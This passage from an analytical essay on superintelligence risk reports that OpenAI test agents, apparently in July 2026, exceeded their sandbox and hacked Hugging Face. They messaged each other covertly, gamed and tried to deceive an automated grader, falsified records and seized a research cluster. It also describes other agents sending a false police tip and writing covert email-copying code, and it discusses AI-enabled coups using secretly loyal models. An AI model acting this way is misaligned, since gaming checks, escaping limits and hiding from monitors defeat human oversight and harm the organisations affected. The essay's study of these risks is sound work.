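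*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this account and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political systems until they are likely to collapse. It says both assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Such steady improvement is doubtful if institutions are failing, because making advanced chips requires stable supplies of power, money and specialised parts from several countries. Gradual weakening also seems unlikely to lead to collapse within ten years if firms keep adopting AI at their 2026 pace. Much better AI could speed up the process, particularly if governments and armies came to rely on it early.

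### Would people have time to respond?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments for AI risk, said in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in frightening ways. Carlsmith calls such early failures "warning shots" and agrees they would help, but gives several reasons not to rely on them.

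People may recognise a problem and still fail to solve it. A quick fix may change a model's visible behaviour without changing its goals. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will detect, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. Some companies might carry on regardless, for profit or because they think the risk is small. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where emissions remain a problem even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

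Besides intelligence, a hostile AI would need chips to run on, money, and either robots or people willing to work for it. How much its hacking skill mattered would depend on the defences of the time, which other AI systems would probably help to run. Carlsmith notes that a system could outperform every individual and still lose to large organisations with good technology. Factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars.

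An AI could get around some of these limits by paying, persuading or threatening people, or by making itself so useful that they gave it what it needed. The slow spread of robots gives people some protection, but that protection shrinks as companies automate more factories, vehicles and weapons.

### What RAND found about extinction

Killing everyone is harder than taking control. In a 2025 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its national security work, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not show that any of these would certainly succeed, but they couldn't rule out extinction either.

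RAND researchers thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even after a nuclear winter, because people are so numerous and widespread. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would take enormous quantities of much stronger greenhouse gases, which would be hard to produce in secret. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers considered pandemics the bigger threat. But even a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave about 800,000 people alive, and some communities would isolate themselves.

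In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get help from people while hiding its purpose, and keep running without anyone to maintain it. He concludes that this is possible but would be extremely difficult. He wants more work on safety but doesn't recommend stopping AI research.

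Extinction is a very demanding standard, though, since a war that killed billions and left the survivors powerless would not meet it. A superintelligence might also find a method that RAND's analysts missed, but that would be true whatever the analysts had found, so the possibility adds little evidence by itself.

The more important limitation is that the obstacles RAND identifies are greatest for an AI that attacks a working society. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the AI already has governments' trust and an economy full of robots before it kills anyone. By then it no longer needs people to maintain it, and nobody can stop it. The study is therefore good evidence against sudden extinction by an AI with few physical resources, but it is much less informative about what could happen after people had lost control.

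### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

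Most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face. After that attack, they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

An agent's "motive" here means the aim that appears in its written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve in the required way. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and to a much lesser extent to steal the answer key. OpenAI puts more emphasis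 on agents looking for solutions. In either case, the attack gained them nothing, because the grader OpenAI was using didn't check the method.

The incident supports part of the argument for loss of control. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which OpenAI did not want. The agents also gathered passwords and access to computers because these were useful for a narrow goal, much as Bostrom's second thesis predicts. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), dangerous power-seeking also requires a system to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The agents' detailed reasoning about how OpenAI would grade them comes close to such knowledge.

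Other findings fit the argument less well. The agents showed little interest in preserving themselves, and some ruined their own chance of passing by taking risks to get information for the group. Activity fell sharply when many of the runs ended on 12 July. The investigators found agents trying to falsify records, with small-scale success in about 7% of the transcripts, but the reasoning they saw was always about deceiving the automatic grader, not people. Nothing they report suggests that the agents had aims beyond the test.

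The investigation had important limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

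Other companies had similar problems in 2026. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models and a Google Gemini model each got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

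A series of computer outages in November caused alarm but does not belong on this list. The American homeland security secretary said that an unnamed contact in technology believed superintelligence could be responsible, although the secretary was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators found ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

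### Early loss of control or bad security?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the most alarmed view of the attack. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with the simple cheating of six months earlier and feels that it is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to catch them. If the company kept handing more of its work to AI, the group might come to control the development of later models, and by then governments and armies might depend on those models too.

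Stuart Russell also said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control for a time, because its restrictions had failed and its managers didn't understand what was happening. But OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the same day a security alert led it to investigate, and its account doesn't describe any difficulty in stopping them.

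Others think the attack mainly shows that OpenAI managed its security badly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about similar activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admits it wasn't using its best monitoring on these tests, and believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack.

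In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from sociologist Charles Perrow's term for disasters that complicated systems produce when several small faults combine. OpenAI has evidence that ordinary precautions help. It repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT and found that they could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, a company that ran a hundred times as many agents might still see about as many attempts as before.

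Bad security explains how the agents got so far, but not why they tried. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A few refused. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* still criticises the company for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic".

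Cotra's "more than 50%" is harder to accept. Nobody can measure the distance to a takeover, and the missing part may be the hardest. The agents would need goals that lasted beyond a single test and would have to hide from people for months. But a more capable group could do great damage without meeting either condition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that such a group, with similar faults, might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would approach the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step.

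The attack was also a first test of Garfinkel's prediction. People did notice the problem, and in response OpenAI paused some of its training and required much closer monitoring. But almost eight weeks passed between the first signs in May and the decision to stop the tests, and during that time the agents made little effort to hide from people.

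## Could a small group of developers do it?

OpenAI's managers decided when to start and stop those tests, and nobody outside the company had a say. People who say that a few companies could end history usually claim that few people do the decisive research, few firms can afford it, and few people could end up holding the power it creates. The evidence that research and spending are concentrated is strong, but it doesn't establish that power would be too, because a company can lead in a technology and still depend on many other people, or lose its lead before it can use it.

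### Researchers, money and chips

Only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models, according to the Greek outlet Infocom's summary of a 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that most research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders find it hard to tell how fast AI is improving.

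Hinton and his co-authors think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Control of the chips would then matter much more than the number of people, and one executive with a large data centre could direct more research than the whole field does today.

The spending is even more concentrated. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. That was 77% more than the year before. In September, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

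Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record and raised $81.3 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the company. That sum would cover about six weeks of the four companies' planned spending.

### The outsiders they depend on

The developers depend on many other companies, as well as on investors, customers and governments. Nvidia designs most of the chips, although Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from larger companies, some of which sell competing models. Investors have to keep paying for data centres years before those earn their cost back, and customers have to keep buying. Governments can refuse permits, restrict chip exports or open investigations,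 as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did into several AI companies in 2026.

Each of these could slow a developer down, but many have reasons not to. Nvidia sells more chips when developers build faster, and governments want their own country to lead. Cutting chip supplies would take time to work, because installed chips would keep running. Cutting off electricity would stop a data centre much sooner, unless it had its own generators.

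Most of these outsiders also can't see what the models do. They make the project possible but don't help decide what to train or how to use the models. A few people can therefore start something dangerous with the unwitting help of many thousands, but they would need more active help to turn it into lasting power, unless AI could take the place of those helpers.

### How long a lead lasts

Dario Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by roughly four months. The gap looks smaller on one ranking, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two months after OpenAI began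 releasing Astra.

The top position also changes hands often. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on 7 September on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. Claude Opus 5.5 had taken the lead by the end of the month. Google then said that its Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranked first on the same firm's index of coding agents. Google's releases have made a two-company race look less certain since the blogger Alberto predicted, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that other companies would struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic.

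Public rankings may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. A follower can tune its model to the same benchmarks or train it on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). Rankings also leave out unreleased models, such as those METR saw at Anthropic. If a leader used a model for six months before releasing it, and open developers published theirs immediately, open developers who appeared four months behind would actually be ten months behind.

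A short lead could be worth much more if AI sped up the leader's research. Suppose a company is four months ahead of rivals who keep working at the old pace. In the four months they need to reach its present position, the company would make progress that used to take eight months if AI doubled its research speed, or 40 months if AI made it ten times faster.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is about a factor of two. Eight months is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the time horizon grew more than fourfold in that period. Forty months is the gap between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of a few minutes, and the models of July 2026. A company forty months ahead would have far better tools than its rivals.

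The calculation assumes that the rivals don't speed up too. If they also reached the tenfold pace once they got to the point where the leader sped up, the gap would stop growing at 40 months of progress at the old pace. If everyone reached the tenfold pace at the same time, the leader would still be ahead by its original four months of progress, but its rivals would cover that distance in only 12 days. Rivals might speed up by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its model's weights or making the same discoveries themselves. A large lead therefore depends on keeping both the best model and the methods behind it secret for months.

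### Would the lead be decisive?

To gain Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", the leader in AI would need the power to dominate even nuclear-armed states before they caught up or attacked first. Hinton and his co-authors warn that a company or state with a small lead could gain such an advantage, and that even the prospect of this could cause an international conflict. They accept that an intelligence explosion, which would make such an advantage most likely, may never happen.

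The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the closest historical test. It lasted from the first American explosion in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949.

| | The American bomb | Leading AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 130,000 at the wartime peak | A few thousand developers, and many more who make chips and build data centres |
| Cost | About $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money | About $725 billion planned by four companies for one year |
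| Lead | Four years | A few months between American companies, and 6 to 12 over China |
| How rivals catch up | Their own physicists, and spies | Their own research, published work and distillation |

The laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, received only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Most of the rest paid for plants that produced uranium and plutonium. So the decisive design work was concentrated then too, but it would have been useless without an enormous industrial effort.

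The monopoly brought the United States much less than one might expect. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and kept its hold on eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that summer. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and its leaders didn't want another war. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to build a bomb. It took four, partly because of Soviet spies, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

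This history is good evidence that a lead of several years in an extraordinary weapon doesn't automatically bring domination. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a company could use its AI to design better AI and extend its lead, which a bomb can't do. Nuclear weapons are also hard to use for anything short of mass killing. A state with superhuman AI hackers might disable a rival's communications without killing anyone, so its leaders might be less reluctant to act.

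In another respect the task is harder now, because anyone who tried to dominate the world would face several nuclear powers, while the United States in 1945 faced none. Some of these powers keep missiles on submarines built to stay hidden and to fire even after an attack on their home country. A group with a lead in AI would have to find or neutralise those weapons before its lead became decisive in Bostrom's sense. Besides good software, that would take sensors, ships and aircraft, which a company would have only if a government lent them.

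### Seizing power with obedient AI

Taking over one country from within is much easier than dominating the world, because the plotters may already control part of the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. According to Davidson's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

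Davidson and his co-authors point out that dictators today need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders, while AI could do the same jobs without refusing. They identify three conditions that would make this more dangerous.

| Condition | How it helps a coup | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders | The leaders no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup |
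| Secret loyalties | Somebody trains an AI to serve them covertly, and an army or government then adopts it | Have outsiders inspect the models and the records of their training |
| Exclusive access | A few people have the best hacking and planning systems before anyone else can defend against them | Give several independent bodies the same abilities |

If a company used a model with a secret loyalty to build its next model, the loyalty might also be passed on, and fewer people would be in a position to notice. This makes automated AI research a risk even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion.

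In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Davidson describes several ways a small group could seize power. Plotters could turn an existing army against its government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle checks and balances gradually. A private army looks least likely within ten years, since it would need factories full of military robots that no government noticed or stopped. An elected leader already has police, soldiers and legal authority, and might need only an AI as good as everyone else's.

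The plan requires AI that reliably obeys the plotters, which developers can't yet guarantee. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human-led coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf, and could hardly ask other people to supervise it. The commenter concedes that an AI handing power back to the plotters would be evidence that alignment was working. The risk that the AI would keep power makes a lasting human dictatorship less likely than Davidson's argument suggests, but it hardly makes a coup attempt less dangerous.

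Short leads also make the plan harder to carry out. If several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's and to defend government networks. This protection fails if one company gets far ahead, or if the government is plotting a coup and orders all the companies to cooperate. The case for concern about a national coup is stronger than the case for a company conquering the world, because a coup needs less of a lead and can draw on power that already exists.

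### Could the group stop?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei as a signatory. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary, which is a weaker request than an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

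By the next day the letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories were the people best placed to stop, but they explicitly acknowledged that no single company could risk dropping out of the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

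OpenAI did interrupt its work that summer. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so this pause lasted less than two weeks. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

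These pauses show that a company can stop for a short time and do useful work while it waits, but not that it would stop for long. A company also loses more progress by pausing as research gets faster. If it is working at twice its old pace, a six-week pause loses what would have been 12 weeks of progress at the old pace. If it is working at ten times that pace, the same pause loses more than a year's worth.

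In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down without halting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can, so an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
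2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei, but the two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, did not. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Business Today, 2026), and his technology adviser, David Sacks, said that companies with dangerous models should slow down on their own. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, Alberto reports. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company that was winning had suggested it.

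The White House chose to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September six companies signed its one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but none of these promises limits the pace of development. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

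Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum controls and for the board committees to meet (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

Anthropic went further on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model to make later ones more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller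 research projects continue. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

The 14-day wait is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes that an AI improving itself without human help would need six more generations to reach some critical level, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Even then, companies could still improve the next model by other means during the wait.

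Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His figures imply that if all the leading American companies stopped, Chinese developers would catch up within about a year. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, since in that case fear of China would no longer be a reason to continue.

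The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains the difficulty using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. The players may both pause, both race, or both prefer a pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which is what Amodei expects China to do. He therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports, but in the model this case ends only when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe.

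A follower that did want a pause would still need to know that the leader had stopped. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests only where other countries could detect them from a distance, so it left out underground ones. Later arms treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but Mowshowitz says the American companies haven't yet given their evaluators the full access they promised, and a treaty would also require China to admit evaluators.

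## Is superintelligence a story that serves other interests?

Much of the evidence about superintelligence comes from companies that profit when people believe their products are powerful. Some critics conclude that the prediction is mainly a way to gain money and influence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, O’Sullivan describes the warnings of people like Sam Altman and Elon Musk as "politics masked as predictions."

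The critics make four charges, and each needs different evidence:

- Talk of superintelligence raises money and prestige.
- It invites rules that favour the companies already in the lead.
- It draws attention away from the harm AI does now.
- It repeats old religious or utopian patterns.

### Money and prestige

O'Sullivan argues that investors tolerate enormous losses from a company building "humanity's last invention" because ordinary business measures seem irrelevant to it. Executives who warn of catastrophe also make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to prevent it.

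The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the charge in their book *The AI Con* (2025). An extract, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, traces AI hype to the 1950s, when American researchers sought military funding by stressing the contest with the Soviet Union and claiming that people are only complicated machines. Bender thinks warnings of extinction are hype too, because they present AI as powerful enough to kill everyone. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she says that "doomers" and "boosters" hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end".

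Anthropic's record share sale in November 2026 offers a test of this question, because a company uses its prospectus to tell investors why they should buy. In their letter, the founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026). According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company also cites an estimate that AI will have a $22.5 trillion impact on the world economy through 2031, and suggests that this is probably too low.

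Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is imperfect evidence, because lawyers have reasons to keep a prospectus dull, but it suggests that promises of great power, unlike warnings of extinction, help to sell shares.

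Companies have also done things that cost them money. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, yet on 30 November it announced that it had delayed its next training run and paused general releases. That is hard to explain as marketing, although the banks were due to set the share price on 18 November, so investors had probably committed their money before they heard about the delay. A company that has just raised so much money can also easily afford a delay of several weeks. Anthropic's concern is probably sincere, but the delay doesn't show how much the company would give up for it.

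Other people issued the same warnings with little or nothing to sell. Irving John Good published his argument in 1965, before today's kind of AI company existed. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, though Hanna later told KQED that he works there. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that would ruin the companies their warnings supposedly promote. All these people can gain readers, donations or reputation, but the commercial motive doesn't explain their views.

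### Rules that suit the leaders

O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised the worry about regulation soon after ChatGPT appeared, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. Altman had proposed to Congress that the government license powerful future models. O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that small firms and open-source developers would struggle to meet licensing requirements. He also pointed out that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available. Companies therefore promised little about the products they were already selling.

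El Louadi (2025) adds in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the leading firms escape competition and privacy law by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety. When an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture.

Suppose, for example, that a licence costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic would pay less than a tenth of 1% of its revenue, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to close. But the licence might still be a good idea. Aircraft certification also favours large manufacturers, and it makes flying safer.

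So far, leading companies have often opposed rules motivated by fear of catastrophe. A 2024 California bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it cautious support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Companies that wanted to use fear to keep out small rivals should have welcomed a bill that applied mainly to very large models, unless they expected a weaker one.

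The White House accord of September 2026 fits O'Sullivan's complaint better, since it leaves companies to regulate themselves. But fear of superintelligence doesn't explain the accord well, because the president who signed it dismissed the warnings and cared more about winning the AI race than about slowing it.

### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan gives examples of people already harmed by AI or by the work of building it. In Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices direct workers' movements and monitor their breaks. Content moderators, many of them in poorer countries, watch violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He argues that these people get less attention when politicians discuss extinction. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* likewise told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

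Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each person to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one style so that only the content would differ. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

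Reading about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points.

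In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence is therefore fairly good that a few headlines don't distract ordinary readers from immediate harms.

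However, critics are mostly worried about governments, newspapers and funders. A person can worry about two problems more easily than a parliament can legislate on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to regulators' attention, research money and the choice of experts. O'Shaughnessy describes a Senate hearing at which Altman avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright by talking about systems that didn't yet exist.

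Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little sign that concern about extinction has distracted politicians from AI's present harms. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics and funding for it held steady or grew. This shows that concern about extinction didn't crowd out everything else, but not how much more attention present harms would have received without it.

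Some measures would help with both present and future harms. Outside inspectors with full access to a company's models, for example, could look for discrimination as well as signs of sabotage. The attack on Hugging Face also makes the division between the two kinds of harm less clear, because it damaged a real company in a way that people had long called science fiction.

### An old religious pattern

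Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. Extropians and cosmists hope that minds very different from ours will spread through space. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

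DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres' summary of their 2024 paper, argues that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres writes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that eugenicists who had hoped to perfect humanity by controlling who had children went on to imagine a superior species that would replace it. Torres, who was a longtermist for years, adds that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it share a vision of paradise and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

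In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the term draws attention to assumptions that outsiders easily miss, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Torres also calls TESCREAL "a new, secular religion", with a heaven that people build themselves. Brennan replies that the real disagreement is factual, because someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

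Brennan is right about what would settle the argument. Predictions of superintelligence could be true even though they resemble prophecies, with a day of reckoning, a small group who saw it coming, and paradise or destruction afterwards. Nuclear missiles are real, and a sober description of nuclear war also has a day of destruction and a few people who warned of it. The resemblance is still a reason for caution, because people who find such stories attractive may accept them on weaker evidence. Cal Newport thinks this happened after ChatGPT came out, when people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began asking what would happen *when* it did.

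### What a motive can and can't show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence for a chemical structure, but experiments later confirmed this one. Superintelligence could likewise be possible even if the idea is profitable and has an ugly history.

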